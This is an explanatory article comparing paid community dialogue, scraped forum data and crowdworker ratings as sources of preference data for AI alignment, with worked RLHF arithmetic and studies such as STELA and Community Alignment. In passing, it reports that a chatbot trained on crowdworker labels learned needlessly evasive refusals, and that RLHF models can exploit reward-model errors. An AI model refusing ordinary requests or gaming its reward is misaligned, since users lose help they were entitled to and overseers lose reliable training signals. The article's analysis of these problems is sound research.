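# Paid community dialogue as a source of preference data for AI alignment

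## What is paid community dialogue, and how do people's judgements reach a model?

Between December 2022 and March 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind paid 44 people in the United States $75 an hour to discuss a chatbot's answers in small groups. When a participant objected that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers turned the objection into a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They arrived at 38 rules in this way (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024, *STELA*).

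In paid community dialogue, a developer or research team pays members of a defined group to discuss how an AI system should behave. It is one source of preference data, which are records of the model behaviour people favour. Developers use these records to train or steer a model, and they need them because many qualities of an answer have no automatic test. A program can check a sum, but it can't check which of two poems about a goldfish is better, an example Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models. People can still say which poem they like. Lambert adds in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which is why developers mostly collect judgements.

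### Three sources of evidence about what people want

The cheapest evidence is scraped text, which is writing or behaviour that a developer collects from the internet without asking or paying the authors. Language models learn from enormous quantities of it before anyone rates their answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being included in a model from taking part in decisions about it, and people whose text is scraped are only included.

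Crowdworker ratings come from paid online workers who, each working alone, score model answers, rank them or choose between them. Developers usually buy these ratings from specialist vendors, who work from long written instructions about what counts as a good answer. In paid community dialogue, people instead explain their judgements, usually in front of others who may disagree.

| | Scraped text | Crowdworker rating | Paid community dialogue |
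|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of data | A post, page or comment, or a trace of behaviour such as a click | A prompt, two answers and a choice between them, or a score for one answer | A remark in a transcript, often an objection or a suggestion |
| Who supplies it | Anyone who published online, for purposes of their own | An online worker, usually through a vendor | Members of a group that the organisers defined beforehand |
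| Consent and pay | Neither | The worker accepts a paid task | Participants agree to take part and receive payment |
| Reasons on record | Only where an author happened to give them | Seldom, though some interfaces have room for notes | Yes |
| Do participants hear each other? | Sometimes, in a comment thread, but not about the model's answers | No | Yes in a group, no in a one-to-one interview |

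The columns overlap in practice, because a dialogue can also produce ratings. Participants in the DeepMind sessions scored each sample conversation on a seven-point scale before and after the discussion.

The sources also differ in whether they record preferences, values or norms. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A value is something a person cares about and uses to judge options, such as honesty. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about how to behave.

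One of the sample conversations illustrates a preference, a value and a norm. A chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship for a doctorate. One participant would have preferred the chatbot to say that it could not decide the matter and to refer the user to someone who could, which is a preference between two answers. Another did not want people to be discouraged from higher education, which expresses a value. The researchers' eventual rule against making assumptions about the user is a norm, and it also applies to conversations unrelated to scholarships.

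AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and much of it has treated preferences as an adequate stand-in for those values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, so a recorded choice is indirect evidence of what someone cares about. This matters when choosing a source of preference data, because the main method of training on human judgements uses only the choice.

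### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second model that developers train on human choices to predict which answer people would prefer.

The process starts when a worker reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces also let the worker rate how much better it is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, but the training step reduced these ratings to a choice of one answer over the other. Both answers may be wrong, and the label records only which one the worker preferred.

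Developers then fit the reward model. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward *r*. To connect rewards to choices, developers assume a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Lambert derives the formula above in *Lecture 2* of the same course, by assuming that each answer has a positive strength *p* and that A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives the formula.

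Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If 70% of choices favour A, then 0.7 = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so exp(−gap) = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and the gap is about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the worker's choice. Suppose 70 out of 100 workers chose A. A gap of 0.85 gives an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a gap of zero and 0.95 for an overconfident gap of 3. In practice, the reward model is trained on many thousands of prompts, mostly with far fewer judgements each, and has to generalise across them.

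However, quite different populations can produce the same gap of 0.85. Every worker might lean mildly towards A, choosing it seven times in ten, or seven workers in ten might always choose A while the other three always reject it. The gap also combines the effects of everything that influenced the choice, including accuracy, tone, length, the worker's own culture and the layout of the screen.

In the last step, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and without it the model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

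### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces human raters with an AI that compares answers against a constitution, a written set of principles that a model is trained to follow. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) to make a chatbot less harmful without collecting human labels for harm. Their version had two stages.

In the supervised stage, the researchers gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first complied and named an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer without the harm. The new answer advised against breaking in because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeated the critique and revision several times, each time with a randomly chosen principle, and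 trained the model on the final versions.

The second stage was much like RLHF, except that an AI compared the answers. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included a principle. One sample principle that Anthropic (2023) published was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers fitted a reward model to these AI choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and used it to train the chatbot. People's judgements about harm therefore reached the model through the wording of the principles rather than through thousands of separate comparisons.

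Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. The instructions may partly explain this preference, because the researchers had told workers to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the method was partly meant to reduce evasiveness.

The practice has changed considerably since 2022. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert now describes AI feedback as the default and estimates that it costs under one cent per comparison, against $1 to $10 or more for human feedback, although leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Claude uses this document to generate training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.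 Developers also now use rubrics, which list criteria for an AI judge to use when scoring answers to a particular prompt. All of these methods start from written criteria that somebody has to choose.

### Why dialogue fits written principles better

Ninety minutes of group discussion produces few choices but many reasons. The DeepMind sessions covered six to ten sample conversations each, so the 44 participants could have given at most 440 ratings before discussion. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands. Dialogue therefore supplies far too few comparisons for RLHF, but it can supply plenty of principles. Bai and colleagues trained their model on about ten, and the DeepMind sessions produced 38.

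Outsiders can also inspect written rules more easily than preference labels. Bai and colleagues observed that publishing tens of thousands of labels would reveal little about a model's training objectives, because nobody can take in their combined effect. Crowdworkers had rewarded their earlier chatbot for evasive replies to harmful requests, and it learned to evade, sometimes for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable question. If "be evasive" had been a written rule, someone could have removed it. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, make the general point that RLHF leaves values implicit in aggregated choices, while people can read a constitution, cite it and argue with it.

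Losing people's reasons does the most damage when they disagree. One person may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want limits on harmful speech because human dignity comes first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that a record of preferences contains only the two groups' opposite rankings, which makes the dispute look like a difference in taste. In a conversation, each side can answer the other's reason, and they may find a rule that both accept, or at least learn which point divides them.

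Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of plain text as a way to represent values as they are of preferences. For example, the principle "be helpful" doesn't specify how to respond to a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying them helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts is a compromise. People who are asked for principles also tend to offer slogans, which may express a considered position or only loyalty to a political camp. Edelman and colleagues would prefer a more structured representation of values, though they concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

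Their objection applies more to short rules than to dialogue. When a participant says "be helpful", a moderator can ask what that would mean for the student with the exam, and the transcript records the answer. Whoever condenses the transcript into a constitution then decides whether to keep that answer. A bare rule has no room for it, but a document that explains its reasons, like Anthropic's current constitution, could include it.

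Paid community dialogue is a way to find out what to put into a training method, but is not a training method itself. A developer could in principle use it to write the instructions for crowdworkers, or to collect ratings from people who have first listened to each other's views.

### From interviews to voting exercises

Organisers run these dialogues in quite different formats, and the word "dialogue" fits some of them better than others.

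One-to-one interviews, now often conducted by an AI, are at one end of the range. In Moral Graph Elicitation, which Edelman and colleagues present as a case study, a language model asks each participant how a chatbot should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. The questions steer participants away from positions such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice" and towards what they would pay attention to when choosing the chatbot's words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Participants can take as long as they need to explain themselves, but they don't meet anyone during the interview who sees the matter differently.

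Moderated groups provide that encounter, but each participant has less time to speak. The DeepMind sessions had four to six participants, which leaves each of them 15 to 22 minutes of a 90-minute session even if the moderator never speaks. Larger groups are common elsewhere. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Stanford platform for live spoken discussion among 8 to 15 people, who exchange viewpoints but do not have to reach a consensus or convince each other. This is deliberation in the usual sense, discussion in which participants give reasons and may revise their views. Everyone must be free at the same time, which limits who can take part.

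In online statement-and-vote exercises, people take part whenever it suits them. On Polis, the best-known platform, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies the statements that unite or divide the groups. The largest of the 119 Polis exercises studied in *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a consultation by the German political movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants and over two million recorded opinions. Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis when they trained a model on a constitution written by members of the American public.

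These exercises are conversations only in a loose sense, and Polis's own term, "wiki survey", is more accurate. Participants who disagree with a statement can vote against it or submit a rival one, but they cannot ask its author what it means or give a reason with their vote. In that respect a Polis vote is closer to a crowdworker's rating than to a remark in a focus group, although participants write the statements.

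Some organisers therefore use the vote to find disagreements and a meeting to discuss them. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes this approach at vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. By 17 December 2024, 104 people had voted on Polis. Three days later, 44 people attended a workshop in Taipei, where they voted on the most divisive statements, discussed them, and voted again. Only some of the workshop participants had voted on Polis, so the others were discussing disagreements identified without their input.

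## What do scraped text and crowdworker ratings capture, and what do they miss?

Developers can also turn votes on online forum comments into preference data. Unlike people who vote on Polis, who know that someone is collecting their opinions, forum users usually don't vote for that purpose.

### Preferences read from forum votes

In 2023, researchers at Stanford released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based forums. Each entry pairs two comments on the same question and marks the one readers preferred. In one entry, a user with ten pounds of raspberries asks how to separate them into individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down connective tissue, and the other explains how raspberry stains fade from a dress.

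A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Scores alone are a poor guide to preference because early comments have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. Suppose one comment appears at noon and ends with 40 points, while another appears at three o'clock and ends with 90. The second scored higher in less time, so readers probably liked it better. If it had appeared first, its lead could have come from visibility alone, and the researchers would have discarded the pair.

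This rule removes one distortion but leaves others. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so voters aren't judging independently. The Stanford team warned that a model trained on these votes may not predict how people would vote without seeing the score, or after discussing the comments with others. The higher-scoring comment also isn't necessarily more accurate. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

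Researchers still train on this dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, uses four of its subreddits. Others now collect different signs of approval. Those listed in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) include bounties awarded to answers on programming and mathematics forums, upvotes on jokes and short stories, and 7,084 comments on law and policy, labelled by whether a change was made.

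The largest of these efforts, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers ranked by users' votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. As the number of pairs grew, the models became steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. The larger models also improved at recognising correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. However, more votes brought no clear improvement in predicting subjective preferences, such as which of two answers a chatbot user liked more. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly responsible, because some of the subjective tests favoured longer or richer answers, while style affected their models' judgements less as training went on.

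They also found that a model trained only on votes from the mathematics board did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on votes from the whole network. Both reward models therefore probably learned to recognize general quality, such as correctness and relevance, rather than the values of any particular group.

### Norms inferred from what a community accepts

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to infer what a particular community considers appropriate. A question about weight loss, for example, calls for different replies in a medical advice forum and a peer support group. They treat a reply as accepted if members upvoted it, answered it, shared it or let it stand. They then assume that a new reply fits the community's norms if it resembles accepted replies in similar situations.

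The method has five steps:

1. A language model called an encoder converts every past post and accepted reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Given a new post, the method finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the accepted replies to them.
3. It measures the distance *d* between each candidate reply and each of those accepted replies.
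4. It gives each candidate a density score, which is high when many accepted replies lie nearby.
5. It labels the denser of two candidates "preferred" and the other "rejected", and trains the model on these pairs. The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model.

The density score is an average over the accepted replies:

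density = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. A candidate one σ from every accepted reply scores exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. At three σ it scores exp(−4.5), or about 0.01.

Gerard and Volkova first tested the density score on seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset, which includes readers' votes. They calculated density from the comments alone. Readers had preferred the denser comment of each pair 57% to 72% of the time, depending on the subreddit, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on the votes predicted the preferred comment 65% to 80% of the time. The two methods were almost equally accurate on a history forum, at 72% and 74%, but differed widely on a social science forum, at 64% and 80%.

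That is a respectable result for a method that uses no voting data. But the pool of past replies in this test included both winning and losing comments, so the density score measured how typical a comment was, and typical comments tended to be popular. The score was also most accurate where voters agreed most strongly, which makes it least informative on questions that divide a community, where a developer most needs guidance.

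Gerard and Volkova mainly applied the method to communities without preference labels: eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and a Russian-language community documenting a conflict. They trained a small model (2.8 billion parameters) on each. Three AI judges then assessed replies for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how well a reply matched the community's tone and style. On a sample of 200 examples, the AI verdict agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time.

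The judges preferred the density-trained model to the unadapted one in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but preferred it to a model fine-tuned on the community's text in only 54% to 58%. (The paper gives the second figure for the Reddit support group as 53.8% in one place and 58.8% in another.) Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on that text, and density adds a little more.

Neither criterion measured whether a reply would be good for the person receiving it. In an eating disorder group, a reply can sound exactly like a member's and still do harm. AI models and outside experts judged the replies without asking the members.

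The method can rank candidate replies arbitrarily when they are unlike anything the community has accepted. In one such case, a user wrote that pharmacies were selling their own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, during a shortage. A real member replied that nobody could guarantee the safety of these versions. The training process generated two candidate replies, both useless: a muddled question from a supposed pharmacist and a definition of the keto diet. The method ranked the keto definition higher, and the training step would have treated this arbitrary ranking as a preference.

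### The case for scraping

Scraping costs very little. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o read comments from political and diet subreddits and wrote questions and the answers each community would give. For a question on taxing legal marijuana, it wrote that r/Liberal would want the money to fund public services and health, and that r/Anarcho_Capitalism would want minimal taxes or none. Generating the data cost about $2 for politics and $5 for diet. The researchers then fine-tuned models to answer as each community would. They scored these models against answers that GPT-4o had also written, though human annotators checked those answers.

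Forum text is also unprompted, in that people in an eating disorder forum wrote their posts before any researcher asked them a question. As He and colleagues point out, survey respondents adjust sensitive answers to seem more acceptable, some people never respond, and stigma makes both problems worse for marginalised groups. Gerard and Volkova add that asking people with eating disorders to label examples could re-traumatise them.

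*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a community's own rules, wikis and guides can legitimately stand in for early consultation with its members. Members can contest these documents and have often argued over them, so the documents contain trade-offs that the community has already worked through. On r/changemyview, for instance, users invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and the wiki explains what makes an argument effective there. A developer building a model to assess arguments could start from the wiki and approach members later with something specific to discuss. This would spare members from explaining their community to every new researcher.

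Such documents are much closer to the product of a dialogue than a vote count is, because they are written as rules and often include reasons. They can also specify what researchers have permission to scrape. Zent and colleagues report that r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview have published guidelines that do this.

Zent and colleagues acknowledge several of the proposal's limits. It suits communities with lasting goals and a habit of discussing them, and even there, organisers and active contributors have more influence than people who mostly read. A wiki written for newcomers will also leave many of a developer's questions unanswered. The examples of models built this way are hypothetical, so nobody yet knows how much direct consultation a good set of documents would replace. Zent and colleagues also regard participation as work, so they don't think members' enthusiasm excuses researchers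 from paying them.

### The case against scraping

The first objection is the lack of consent. The Stanford team collected comments under Reddit's terms of use but had no agreement with Reddit, and under those terms users own what they write. Somebody who upvotes a cooking tip has not agreed to help train a chatbot. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance by a community should not count as consent or endorsement.

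Scraped text also overrepresents the people who stayed. If the regulars on a support forum mock anyone who recommends seeing a doctor, people who would recommend it may leave or fall silent, and after a year the accepted replies may look like a consensus against doctors. The remaining text doesn't show whether the dissenters were persuaded or left. A paid dialogue could at least recruit some of those who left.

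The model learns harmful norms along with harmless ones. If members of a diet forum routinely encourage each other to skip meals, such replies will have a high density, and the method will train the model to produce them. A group that coordinates its votes could shift the norms deliberately. Gerard and Volkova state that any correction requires steps outside the method, such as filtering the data, and that the method is unsuitable for aligning general-purpose models.

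They also recommend consulting the people affected before deploying such a model in a sensitive community. This weakens one of the main arguments for scraping, because someone still has to talk with vulnerable people. Scraping can postpone that conversation, and perhaps shorten it by giving them a working model to react to.

Donated chat logs avoid the problem of consent. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records a volunteer's conversations with chatbots and shows a banner while it is recording. Conversations stay on the volunteer's computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can delete them or rate them with a thumbs up or down. The extension then uploads any conversations the volunteer hasn't deleted to a public dataset.

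These logs show what people ask for, which forum posts and a researcher's list of prompts can't do reliably. But donors are hard to find. The collection held over 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but most came from existing datasets, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the extension had few users. It also worked only with open models, while many people preferred closed ones for everyday use. Volunteers who install such a tool are unlikely to resemble chatbot users in general. The ratings are also limited, because a thumbs down doesn't show what went wrong.

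### What a rating leaves out

Crowdworkers know they are supplying data, and they judge answers that a model produced. However, the usual task records only which answer they picked. If one rater finds answer B slightly dull and another finds it insulting, both are recorded as preferring A. Raters often follow a developer's instructions, so the label may not reflect their own taste. Zent and colleagues also object that raters judge answers outside any situation where the consequences would matter to them. They usually do so only once, although people's standards change as they see more of a system's output.

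Pooling the labels then hides disagreement. Suppose that 60% of raters belong to a group that picks answer A over answer B nine times in ten, and the other 40% belong to a group that picks A only twice in ten. The pooled share of choices for A is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

Most people in this population strongly favour A, a large minority strongly favours B, and nobody mildly favours A. The 62% figure makes it look as if the population has a mild preference for A.

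Training can make matters worse for the minority. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% share gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and β is the weight of that penalty. At the optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the model starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the odds become exp(4.9), or roughly 134 to 1. The model then writes A more than 99% of the time, including for the 40% of people who would reject it 80% of the time.

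Suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that chooses answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the other 40% belong to a group that chooses B 80% of the time. If everyone receives A, the answer matches a person's choice 62% of the time on average. Giving A to the first group and B to the second would raise that to 86%. A developer can't do this with pooled data, which no longer record who chose what. The developer would need to keep the raters' identities and collect enough choices from each rater to tell the groups apart.

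### Preferences that no available answer expresses

Even perfect records of who chose which answer are of limited use if the answers are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters can show which one they like best, but not that they wanted a religious one.

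The Bradley–Terry formula makes the problem exact. Let *t* be how religious an answer is, *w* how much a rater values that, and *q* everything else about the answer that the rater cares about. The reward is then r = w·t + q, and the gap between two answers is:

r_A − r_B = w(t_A − t_B) + (q_A − q_B)

When the two answers are equally religious, t_A − t_B is zero and *w* disappears from the formula, so collecting more ratings of the same answers won't help estimate *w*.

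Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated how often this happens in a study that first appeared in 2025 and was revised in February 2026. They commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced answer in between.

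Most of the requests used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each chosen answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on its scale and averaged each participant's scores.

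They then gave the same requests to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama that were current in early 2025. An AI judge scored the models' answers on the same scales. Its scores matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the scale and language.

Participants' answers varied widely in every country, while the models' answers were much alike. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two scales, but only 41% of participants scored at or above the lowest model score on both. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The two scales explained little of the difference between countries. Giving each country its own model would therefore not have solved the problem, because the disagreement was mostly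 among people in the same country.

The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The researchers excluded these cases because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave participants two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. That reason is sound, but the choices also suggest that many people are content with an ordinary chatbot answer to an everyday request. When the researchers put these cases back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values. The study shows that models express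 a narrower range of values than people choose when they have the option, but it does not show that models disappoint 59% of their users.

### Negatively correlated sampling

The answers that raters compare lack variety because of how developers generate them. Developers usually draw each answer independently, from one model or several, with some randomness in the choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. More randomness did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values.

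A rough calculation shows why drawing more answers is impractical. If every answer had the same independent chance *p* of expressing traditional values, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, which makes *p* about 4%. A set would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is too many for a rater to compare carefully.

In negatively correlated sampling, once a set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with a single instruction that asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". The model can then consider the other answers as it writes each one. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

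When GPT-4o answered the request "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every answer began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one treated procrastination as a sign of needing a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Raters who choose among the second set reveal something about how they think a chatbot should treat them.

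The researchers also tested whether the extra variety helps in training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and generated candidate answers in three ways. An AI judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed a target value, and the researchers trained Llama models on these choices. They then measured how often the judge found that the trained model expressed the value better than the original did, so that 50% means no change. These are the results for the smaller Llama model with DPO:

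| Source of candidate answers | Secular-rational | Traditional | Self-expression | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, drawn independently | 53% | 49% | 68% | 51% |
| 21 models, drawn independently | 53% | 56% | 63% | 62% |
| One model, negatively correlated | 70% | 81% | 96% | 81% |

The researchers tested four training methods on two sizes of model for each of the four values, giving 32 combinations. Negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of them. One model with a better instruction therefore produced more useful training data than 21 models without it. The experiment shows that a model can learn these values from such data, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with the outcome, because an AI judge both chose the answers and marked the results. It also covers only two scales, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the evidence for other kinds of preference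 is weaker.

### Ratings with reasons attached

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers at each turn of a short conversation. The researchers told them to follow their own opinions rather than guess what the company might value.

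The dataset keeps information that the usual task discards. Raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. One preferred an answer about children "for its measured advice" and because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace. Auditors checked samples of these explanations, and the researchers removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed quality checks, including some suspected of using AI to write their responses. The dataset also records which rater made each choice. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten raters each. A developer could use these records to detect the two groups in the pooling example.

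The researchers wrote a common set of prompts so that they could compare different people's reactions to the same request. They excluded politics, human rights, and physical and mental health, among other subjects, from this set. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions invited them to discuss religion, politics or family. But those conversations differ from person to person, so the dataset has the least direct evidence of disagreement on the subjects where people probably disagree most. All raters also had to write their explanations in English for the auditors, which created a language barrier.

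Better-designed ratings like these capture some of what dialogue does. A developer can find out that a minority keeps choosing B, and can often read why. But no one can ask those raters a follow-up question, or show them the majority's reasons to see whether they change their minds. The raters also still choose from responses written by a model, and even the improved method produced no traditional answer for 40% of the everyday requests.

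Before their survey, Zhang and colleagues ran an exercise that was closer to a dialogue. They invited about 200 people in each country to use Remesh, a platform where participants write responses and vote on each other's. Anyone who disliked all the answers offered could describe a better one, and for four of the prompts everyone wrote the answer they wanted. From these responses, the researchers learned that the two value scales were especially good at distinguishing what people wanted, and they built the survey mainly around them.

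## What did moderated community groups ask for that developers had not?

In 2022, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules for its chatbot Sparrow in consultation with domain and legal experts. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that a primary goal of using rules was to include the views of users and affected groups. A few months later, Bergman and colleagues took up that idea in the company's STELA study, asking members of four communities in the United States what they found inappropriate in a chatbot's answers. The researchers then compared the resulting rules with those developers had written for Sparrow, Claude and Llama 2.

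The communities were women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers chose them partly because each has a history of marginalisation and partly because they could recruit participants from them for a first study.

### How STELA turned discussion into rules

In the first of the study's four stages, the researchers produced conversations for people to discuss. They recruited experts on hate speech, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, who listed themes of abusive language about each community. One theme was the suggestion that Latinos are in the country illegally. For each theme, the researchers prompted a DeepMind language model to play both sides of a conversation in which a user steers a chatbot into saying something inappropriate. This gave them hundreds of conversations per theme, which they read in random order until they found at least one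 they could use.

They wanted ambiguous cases, so most of their prompts contained phrases such as "subtly imply" or "well-meaning but". They rejected obviously harmless conversations, which would have left little to discuss, and very toxic ones, which would have upset participants needlessly. They also shortened some conversations and reworded the worst passages.

In a conversation for the African American groups, a user asks why African Americans are underrepresented in tech. The chatbot cites the digital divide. When the user asks what that is, it describes a gap between people who have computers and internet access and people who don't. It adds that socio-economic factors make African Americans less likely to have either. One participant called this "partly correct" but objected that it left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools."

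In the second stage, participants first spent about 30 minutes alone on a survey, where they rated how appropriate each conversation was and could explain their ratings. They then joined a 90-minute video session, where a professional moderator asked them to explain their first answers and respond to each other. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again anonymously. Each community had two sessions. In the first, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers when preparing conversations for the second.

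In the third stage, two researchers separately reviewed their notes and the transcripts, and drafted rules from participants' objections and suggestions for better answers. They then compared drafts and kept even the rules that only one of them had found, so a single objection could become a rule.

Finally, the researchers merged similar rules. Their drafts from the Latino, women's and Southeast Asian groups all had a rule about assuming what the user wants. The merged version forbids the chatbot to assume anything users haven't stated, including their identity and intentions. This is stricter than the draft from the women's group, which ruled out only "too many" assumptions.

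In the fourth stage, four outside experts each checked whether the rules for one community reflected what its members had said. A separate review assessed the whole set against legal, safety and human rights standards. The researchers left the results of this second review out of the 38 published rules because it was not meant to represent participants. They report, however, that consulting experts revealed some tension between community rules and human rights or legal considerations.

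### What the groups wanted

Bergman and colleagues sorted all four sets of rules into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one, so the 38 STELA rules received 47 category labels. The table gives each category's share of the labels in each set.

| Category | What the rules require | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Neutral, unbiased answers | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
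| Helpful | Useful information and context | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | No unfounded assumptions, room for uncertainty | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Considerate | Politeness and regard for the user's feelings | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | Correct information | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | No threats, harassment, stereotypes or incitement | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
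| Honest | No deceit, including about being an AI | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Formal | Professional distance | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Rights-respecting | Respect for fundamental human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Deferential | Putting humanity's interests before the AI's own | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The groups asked more often for balance and context, while the developers' rules put much more weight on preventing harm. Under one STELA rule, the chatbot should give several perspectives on social and political issues, but note clearly if one side has a much stronger factual basis. Participants also wanted sources. One complained that the chatbot didn't explain why something was so, when it could have found a statistic online. Nearly all the groups disliked answers that sounded too certain about complex social questions. Several participants wanted the chatbot to be considerate,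 but never less truthful as a result.

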